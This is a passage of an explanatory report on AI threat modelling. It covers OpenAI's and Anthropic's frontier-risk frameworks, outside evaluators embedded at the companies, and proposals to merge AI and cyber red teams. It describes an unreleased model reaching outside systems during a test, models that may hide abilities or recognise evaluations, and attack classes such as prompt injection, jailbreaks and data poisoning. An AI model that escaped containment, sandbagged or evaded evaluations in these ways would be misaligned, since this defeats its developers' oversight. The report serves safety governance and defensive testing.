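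SAIF also has no entry for bias, so a responsible AI team would need to add its own risks before using the list as a company-wide threat model.

In October 2025 Google extended the framework to agents and gave the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry alliance. CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) incorporates the map into a scheme with five layers of responsibility. It also distinguishes between AI software, platforms and infrastructure sold as services. This suits a product like the bank's assistant better than a split between creator and consumer, because there may be several suppliers between the company that trained the model and the customer who uses it.

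## OpenAI and Anthropic: company-wide assessment with outside evaluators

Google's catalogue begins with attacks that have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, also have to prepare for harms that have not yet happened, such as a model breaking into well-defended computer systems by itself. Both companies write threat models for such harms and test new models against them. In 2026, both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though on quite different terms.

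### OpenAI's threat models for severe harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if it meets five criteria. Someone must be able to describe a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new (meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without advanced AI), and either immediate or irreversible.

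OpenAI writes a threat model for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each area. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models.

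A new model then goes through four steps:

1. **Capability tests.** Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools around it, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a lower bound, because attackers may later find better methods.
2. **Capabilities Report.** The advisory group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as red teaming by experts or an outside evaluation.
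3. **Safeguards Report.** Staff list each way the harm could come about, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. **Decision.** The advisory group recommends release, further tests or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership decides, and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The Safeguards Report has most of the fields of a threat register, although the framework doesn't require each safeguard to have an owner. The report covers only the most severe harms, so it would not include a biased image generator or an assistant that leaks one customer's emails. Other teams need their own records for such problems.

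OpenAI also has a second list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and it divides up the same territory differently:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
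| Self-improvement | A category of its own | Part of "loss of control" |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | A category of its own, with methods still exploratory |
| Highest level for cyberattacks | Critical | Tier 3 |

The two documents describe the highest cyber level in almost the same words but label it differently. Anyone who searches OpenAI's records for that threat has to know both labels, a mismatch that a shared threat model should prevent. The newer framework has one feature worth copying. When OpenAI accepts a residual risk, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning.

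### One threat, from scenario to release

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of how the process handles a single threat. The Preparedness Framework sets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity at a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A single person with such a model might be able to attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

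OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Another unreleased model had recently reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

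After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model was the first to meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI has since released it, and the current version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

A scenario written in April 2025 had thus led to a test whose result changed the company's plans 16 months later. Most threat models have less effect than that. But the 2025 framework never defined the Critical standard, so OpenAI had to work out what would count as sufficient while Astra was in development. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. An outside opinion would have helped, and the framework lets the advisory group ask for one but doesn't require it.

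### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, long before any decision about release, so a pre-release review alone would have come too late. OpenAI therefore wants a *safety case* earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Unlike a test report, which lists what testers tried and what happened, a safety case starts with a claim and must show why the evidence supports it. Critics can then challenge each step of the reasoning. To support the claim that nobody can use a model to cause severe harm, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses harmful requests even under attack, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each argument needs different evidence, and a jailbreak that disproves the first may not affect the other two.

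OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It suggests that the documentation cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and safety arguments for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

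OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a review before the model moves to the next one:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access for frontier training, which OpenAI's strongest models continually test; a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order |
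| Use by staff | Tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, and close monitoring of its behaviour |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale |

The internet rule followed another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The 35 seconds are only partly reassuring because they are counted from the order and exclude the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

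### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its argument in Risk Reports, whose scope, contents and outside review Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August works much like a safety case. Its first threat model concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, in settings where the stakes are high. The argument has eight claims, including these:

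| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they hide | Unlikely |
| The models have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects all behaviour | Somewhat likely |
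| The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes |

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against misalignment that is both unnoticed and pervasive, so the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Four pieces of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic judges that each piece shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

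Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If two tests each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But if both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, they still miss it 30% of the time. Anthropic lists this risk among the report's limitations, noting that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

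The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient is unusual, and it is useful because it gives readers a reason to look for missing threats, but few outside readers can check the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on what it says about itself.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

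Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models before release. The outside tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. That way, outsiders could find failures the company had missed, but they saw little of how it trained and used the model.

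In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. The worst losses of control may happen while staff use a model internally. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research notes that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

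METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers also approved which private information METR could disclose.

### Two kinds of access

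Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

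Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. But the METR staff are less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic can ask them to leave, which a bank can't do.

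OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four agreements, each limited to an agreed subject:

| Evaluator | What it will assess |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
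| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The evaluators publish their own reports, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such agreement. From early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one available only to OpenAI's staff. They will see the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and documents from the safety cases. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete findings. Transluce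 says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can also report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and concludes that OpenAI chose good evaluators but hasn't kept Altman's promise. He also points out that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

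### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic go back to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so there is some record of what happens when an evaluator and a company disagree.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about the use of its models and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the threat model. Anthropic had considered fully automated research, but AI could greatly speed up research and increase the risk well before research was fully automated.

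METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research and was estimating how much AI sped up its work. These changes came after the criticism, which suggests that it had some effect, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons for them.

The August report led to a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the public report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was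 just below two, and that the company said the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

Nobody can measure this precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold of two falls well inside it. METR could, however, show that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private, but only because it had both versions.

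METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of access. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but a rule against disclosing commercial secrets is bound to cover a lot of the evidence when the question is how quickly a company is improving its product. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

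### Who owns the threat model

Both companies control their own threat models. At OpenAI, outside experts may inform the threat models, but the Safety Advisory Group approves them and leadership makes the final decisions. METR could tell Anthropic that a threat was missing and publish the criticism, but Anthropic decided whether to add it to its threat model.

Evaluators can appeal to different people at the two companies. Under a change Anthropic made in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but this doesn't oblige OpenAI to accept a finding.

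Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Claims give an evaluator something definite to test, and they make it hard for a company to praise a vague "independent assessment". But the company writes the claims, so an evaluator who only checks them will miss any threat the company has overlooked. METR found the gap in Anthropic's February argument because it examined the reasoning as well as the survey. An agreement should therefore leave evaluators some time to look for threats that nobody at the company has listed.

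### Do outsiders correct blind spots?

The February survey is good evidence that they can. People who already expect a "no" can easily mistake a missing answer for one, and an outsider had less reason to do so.

Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined hundreds of participants in its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. This is weaker evidence than an outside comparison would be, because Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the result. Still, if the result is right, outsiders add more by questioning what the company concludes from its tests than by trying more jailbreaks.

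That work requires broad access, and critics of OpenAI's programme doubt that its evaluators will have it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

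The criticism of the scopes seems more serious than the criticism of the redactions. An evaluator has seen the evidence that a company redacts and can tell readers, or a board committee, that it matters, but may never learn that evidence outside a narrow scope exists. Evaluators can ask for more access, but they have to know what to ask for, and one way to find out is to read ordinary conversations between employees.

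Time also limits these assessments. METR's study at Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half people for about eleven weeks to assess research across the whole company. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but they depend on those companies for access. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the terms are not yet settled, so it has some reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI. Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI declined partly offsets this, because it gives OpenAI a reason to grant more of them.

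### The White House commitments

Outside scrutiny is about to spread to more companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting those commitments, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. Microsoft, whose external alliance brings specialists into its red team's work, is not among the six.

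Evaluators such as METR investigate open questions, whereas an auditor usually checks a company against a standard. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore start with only each company's own framework to check it against.

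## A proposal to merge AI red teams with cybersecurity red teams

Google has separate red teams for conventional systems and machine learning, while NVIDIA prefers to have both sets of skills on the same team or on adjacent ones. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) go further than either company. They argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of *cyber red teaming*, the much older practice of attacking an organisation's computer systems with its permission. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University or its Software Engineering Institute (SEI). They base their case on reasoning and on a comparison of what the two kinds of red team publish, and they didn't test a merged team against two separate ones.

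### The argument

It has four premises:

1. An AI product such as a chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Attackers take the easiest way in, whatever kind of component it leads through.
2. A red team exists to behave as a real attacker would. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, can't do that.
3. Cybersecurity already has procedures that AI red teams lack, namely rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, an agreed way to disclose flaws, and shared libraries of tools. Extending these would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again.
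4. Cyber red teams will have to learn about AI anyway, because the systems they attack contain more and more of it. They have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

Sinha and colleagues are open to either team absorbing the other. A cyber red team could take on AI specialists, or an AI red team could take on security specialists.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a similar argument in November 2024. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats the activity as part of software testing and evaluation, a field with more than four decades of practice, and warns evaluators against reinventing existing methods. However, software testing is broader than cyber red teaming because it also covers faults that nobody exploits.

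### What 168 papers cover

The evidence about missing procedures comes mainly from an earlier literature review by six of the seven authors and Ellie Soto. They compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming and noted which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

| Stage | 99 AI papers | 69 cyber papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement: agreeing on aims, scope and rules | None | Some |
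| Scanning: probing for machines and services that respond | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis: working out which weaknesses an attacker could use | None | Some |
| Exploiting ordinary software | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The security vendor Adversa AI gives more figures from the review in its *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. Of the 99 AI papers, 93 dealt only with direct attacks through the prompt. About 5% covered the databases that RAG applications search, 1% covered training data, and none covered the infrastructure that hosts the model. Only eight papers reported disclosing their findings to the people responsible.

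Adversa AI also tells security managers that AI red teams miss 40% of the value that cyber red teams deliver. That figure probably comes from its count of stages, six for AI and ten for cyber, but nobody measured how much value each stage delivers.

If the 99 papers were a random sample, a stage missing from all of them would, with 95% confidence, appear in fewer than about 3% of all AI red teaming papers. The review found that the AI and cybersecurity red teaming communities have separate conferences, tools and researchers, so they probably seldom learn from each other.

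But a count of papers is much weaker evidence about what red teams do. A jailbreak paper is written to report the jailbreak, and a university researcher testing a freely downloadable model has no host organisation to agree a scope with. A company's red team does have one, but it rarely publishes its contracts or scan results. The last row of the table may also reflect the choice of papers more than the teams' work. Papers chosen because they are about attacking generative AI will all attack an AI component, and a paper about a network with no AI can't report an attack on AI.

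Accounts of practice do include the missing stages. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's AI red team scanned a video service and broke in through an outdated copy of FFmpeg. Google's red team sets goals and rules before an exercise. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) had already been revised by March 2025, six months before the merger proposal. According to the institute's annex, the guide's first part covers the budget, the choice of contractor, the test environment and whom to alert when something goes wrong, and its last part covers plans for improvement. A guide doesn't prove that anyone follows it, but AI red teams already had published guidance on these stages when the merger was proposed.

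### The case against a merger

Opponents think AI systems differ so fundamentally from ordinary software that each needs a red team focused on its particular problems. Sinha and colleagues themselves make many of the points that support this view.

A typical software flaw is an isolated mistake, such as a web form that doesn't check its input. An engineer can find the faulty line, explain why the attack worked and fix the code. A model's failure may have no faulty line to find, because it may come from a few training examples whose effect appears much later, or occur only in rare circumstances that nobody thought to test. Often even the developers can't explain it. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, adds that models can absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation in ways that standard tests struggle to detect. Peterson works for TrojAI, which sells AI security products, but the point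 is sound. Testers used to checking whether they got in have to learn to measure how often an attack works, and on which version of the model.

Some flaws in machine learning systems are also hard to repair. Researchers have studied altered images that fool classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately. The software vendor Respan, citing 2026 guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, reports that no clean equivalent exists for prompt injection. The lack of a fix undermines the usual disclosure rules, under which the finder keeps quiet for a grace period, the vendor issues a patch, and the finder then publishes. If no patch is possible, publication gives attackers a method that still works.

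Cyber red teams also look mainly for harm to an organisation, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. A chatbot that encourages self-harm, or a hiring model that rejects one group of applicants too often, hurts people outside the organisation, and there may be no attacker. With misalignment, the software itself is the adversary, and the closest equivalent in security is the threat model for a disloyal employee. Sinha and colleagues judged in September 2025 that misaligned systems had so far posed very little risk or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That judgement became harder to defend after an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during a test.

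Finally, a merger could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues cite Peterson for this objection, and note that other researchers want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, with their own rules. Procedures are hard to change once many organisations depend on them. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Sinha and colleagues use this example to argue that AI developers should adopt secure designs before bad habits set in, but it supports the objection equally well, because if companies have to report every AI finding on a form designed for software bugs, they may still be using that form in twenty years.

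### How well the reply works

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers take the easiest route, whatever type of flaw it involves. They add that security is a property of the whole system, since safe components can interact to make an unsafe system, and the right controls can keep a system secure even when some of its components aren't.

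The first part of this reply doesn't work. An attacker's indifference to how they get in is a reason to examine everything, but it doesn't follow that the same people can examine or repair everything. A burglar doesn't care whether he enters through a door or a window, but the owner still needs a locksmith to fix the lock and a glazier to fix the window.

The point about whole systems is much better. In NVIDIA's PandasAI case, for example, the only reliable fix lay outside the model.

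The reply on repairs is also sound, because cybersecurity has dealt with unpatchable flaws for years. BGP is one example, and Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, is another. The industry patches known attacks, adds safeguards that make new ones harder, and puts several layers of defence around the weak component. Sinha and colleagues would do the same for AI. They would record a class of weakness, such as indirect prompt injection, separately from each case of it. In a threat register, a team could then close the entry for one email assistant while the entry for the class stayed open. They also suggest longer grace periods before publication, but since waiting won't produce a patch, these will help only if product teams use the time to restrict what the model can do.

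So the premise about the weakest path holds wherever there is an attacker. The premise about partial testing is still a reason not to call every test a red team exercise, but narrow tests remain useful. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini covered a single function call and still showed that some defences were weaker than they had looked.

The premise about existing procedures holds for planning, legal protection and most disclosure, but is less convincing for tools. Sinha and colleagues describe the open-source tools for AI red teaming as largely research code, in contrast to Kali Linux and Metasploit, which collect many attack tools in one place. But Microsoft's red team already used PyRIT on its own products, and RAMPART has since brought such tests into ordinary engineering work. Sinha and colleagues also provide no figures to show that extending the old procedures would be cheaper.

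Cybersecurity has adapted to cloud services and connected devices, which is encouraging but only partly relevant. Those technologies had familiar flaws in new places, whereas bias in a model is a different kind of flaw.

The conclusion that AI red teaming should be a branch of cybersecurity is therefore too strong where harms to people are concerned. Sinha and colleagues advise a red team to consult psychologists, sociologists or other specialists if the goals of the engagement include such harms. A security team short of time could leave these harms out of the goals, and no later stage would add them, so the responsible AI team needs enough authority to include them.

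### One threat model doesn't require one team

Two teams can share a threat model while reporting to different managers, and the surviving premises mostly support merging the threat models rather than the teams. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the threat model and the tools as two key factors in designing a red team test. The threat model determines what the testers attack and what they count as a failure.

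Suppose a shop's customer service chatbot answers questions from a database of frequently asked questions (FAQ), an example similar to one Adversa AI uses. The AI red team tries to make the chatbot say something offensive and reports that it usually refuses. The cyber red team finds that the FAQ editor has a weak password but rates this as minor because the FAQ is public. Neither team has recorded the serious attack. Someone who guesses the password can add an entry with a false bank account number, and the chatbot will then give that number to every customer who asks how to pay.

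A single threat model would have an entry for the FAQ database, noting that the chatbot repeats whatever the database contains. The cyber red team could see from this entry that the weak password matters much more than the team had thought. The two teams wouldn't have to merge for that, but someone would have to keep the entry up to date and make sure both teams read it.

Putting the testers on one team doesn't guarantee the same result, because the security and AI specialists can still keep separate lists. But a merged team makes it easier for them to consult each other, and job roles in this field often overlap. A small company with three testers has little reason to divide them. In a large company, separate teams can specialise, and the responsible AI team can judge harm without reporting to people whose main concern is break-ins.

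The Cipher Brief argues that traditional red teaming is inadequate for AI, which needs a broader range of techniques and skills, but it still recommends a holistic approach to testing.

### Rules of engagement and mutual duties

CSET notes that "red teaming" has a fairly settled meaning in cybersecurity and a fuzzier one in AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already questioned what the term means in AI and whether the practice amounts to "security theater". A company that orders an AI red team test can't be sure what it will get unless it and the testers agree in writing on what the test will include.

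Before a test, a cyber red team and the host organisation agree on *rules of engagement*, which set the scope, the threat model, the limits on what testers may do, the legal terms and how the testers will report. The rules keep testers from doing accidental damage and protect them from prosecution if they stay within the limits. They also affect what testers find, because the choice of priorities and methods makes some discoveries much more likely than others.

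Sinha and colleagues set out the duties in pairs:

| Subject | The host's duties | The red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | State the scope, the attackers to imitate, the priorities, and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Advise from experience, then follow the rules and the chosen threat model |
| Legal protection | Protect people who test in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
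| Disclosure | Publish a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws as the policy requires |
| Coordination with others affected | Settle who is responsible and keep the red team informed | Carry it out if responsible, and otherwise ask about progress |

The paired duties of host and red team matter because either side can make the other's work useless. If the host hides half the system, the red team will miss flaws, and if the red team exaggerates a flaw, the host may ignore the next report. In cybersecurity, the red team has to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its importance, and the host has to work with the red team on a remedy. AI companies have often neglected the host's duties. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect researchers who test in good faith.

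For the shop's chatbot, the rules might allow testers to edit a copy of the FAQ but not the live one, and forbid them from opening real customers' conversations. The rules should also name the model version, define a successful attack and limit the number of attempts, since success rates mean little without these details. For AI tests in general, Sinha and colleagues add that the parties should estimate the value of the AI assets and the likelihood of an attack, and that the red team should limit its members' exposure to disturbing material and offer them support afterwards.

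Inside one company, the product team takes the place of the host. Legal protection then matters less. The duty to keep the red team informed matters more, because testers may leave the repairs to others, as Microsoft's do. The table doesn't require the host to name an owner for each flaw or set a deadline for its repair, so a company would need to add both requirements.

A third party can also remain exposed even when two others do everything right. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. The agreement also excludes the people whom an AI system may harm. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) call for public participation, which would include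 those people.

### System-level and model-level red teaming

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also find that AI red teams concentrate too much on the model and could learn a lot from cybersecurity. But they don't want red teaming to be purely adversarial. They trace red teaming to the Prussian army's early nineteenth-century war games, where red pieces stood for the enemy, and to later military training in questioning one's own side's assumptions. On this view, a lawyer or a manager can take part as well as a hacker, and testing a finished product comes too late.

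They divide the work into two levels. *Model-level* red teaming looks for the limits and failures of the model. *System-level* red teaming covers everything around it, from the first proposal to the day the company switches the system off. It has seven stages, which the shop's chatbot can illustrate:

| Stage | What the red team examines | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether AI suits the problem, and what the system must never do | Would a better search box be enough? |
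| Design | How parts interact, and how people might misuse or over-trust them | Should it be able to issue refunds? |
| Data | Quality, privacy, access and tampering | Who can edit the FAQ? |
| Development | Outside software, training choices and connections to other systems | Could someone swap the model file? |
| Deployment | Updates, heavy loads and real users' behaviour | If an update fails, can customers still reach a person? |
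| Maintenance | Gradual decline and the quality of monitoring | Would anyone notice if its answers slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | Stored data and systems that still depend on the old one | What happens to the saved conversations? |

Findings at each level help decide what to test at the other. If the system-level testers learn that the chatbot can issue refunds, the model-level testers should spend less time on rude answers and more on fraudulent refunds. If the model-level testers find that the chatbot follows instructions in a customer's message, the system-level testers should check every other source of text that it reads.

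Majumdar and colleagues also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team during development, deployment, production and retirement. Sinha and colleagues' table of duties covers only the host and the red team. A blue team that has followed the chatbot since its design would know to log changes to the FAQ and could say whether the red team's false bank account number set off an alarm.

The scheme's seven stages of questions about technology, law and society could occupy a red team for months, and Majumdar and colleagues do not rank the stages or test the scheme on a real product. A company might keep the inception and design stages to a short meeting for most products and reserve the full process for those that can do serious harm. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and affect society in complicated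 ways, a doubt that also applies to the merger proposal.

### Does the OWASP manual fill the missing stages?

OWASP (2025) published a guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. The guide covers the model, its implementation and the wider system, and recommends teams with members from several functions. OWASP's more practical *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October 2026, divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

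NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the draft that OWASP released for public comment in the summer. On that description, the manual does well on some of the four stages missing from the AI papers and less well on others:

| Missing stage | What the draft offered | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Objectives, the right mix of skills and rules of engagement | Yes |
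| Scanning | Clues to the target's design and defences, and a map of every point where someone can reach or influence it | Largely |
| Vulnerability analysis | Known types of threat laid over that map to produce a test plan | Partly |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Mostly attacks on models, their data and agents | Least clearly |

Reconnaissance is a familiar stage of red teaming, but it changes for AI. A tester may be able to work out which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests, much as a network scanner identifies a server from its replies. Testers then map the system's trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails, which would show that the FAQ editor feeds the chatbot. They can match known threats to the map to decide what to look for, but they still have to establish which weaknesses the system has.

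The exploitation phase covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data and document databases, model extraction, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. The next phase tests whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory or tools and gain further powers. NeuralTrust mentions nothing like the outdated FFmpeg or the FAQ editor's weak password. If attackers take the weakest path, a red team that follows the manual should bring in a conventional security tester for this phase and arrange this during the planning phase.

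The manual's last phase best answers the complaint that AI red teams attack and then leave. Each confirmed exploit is paired with a way to detect it, and the attack becomes an automatic test for later versions of the product and a source of monitoring rules for the blue team. A shared threat model also needs to include the failed attacks, so that another team can repeat them after the next model update.

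Reports use measures such as the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. These make results easier to reproduce, provided the report gives *k*. Neither OWASP nor NeuralTrust says how many teams use the manual or whether it helps them find more flaws. But because the manual calls for a mix of skills on each engagement, a company can try the merger one test at a time, without reorganising its departments first.

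## What studies of practitioners found

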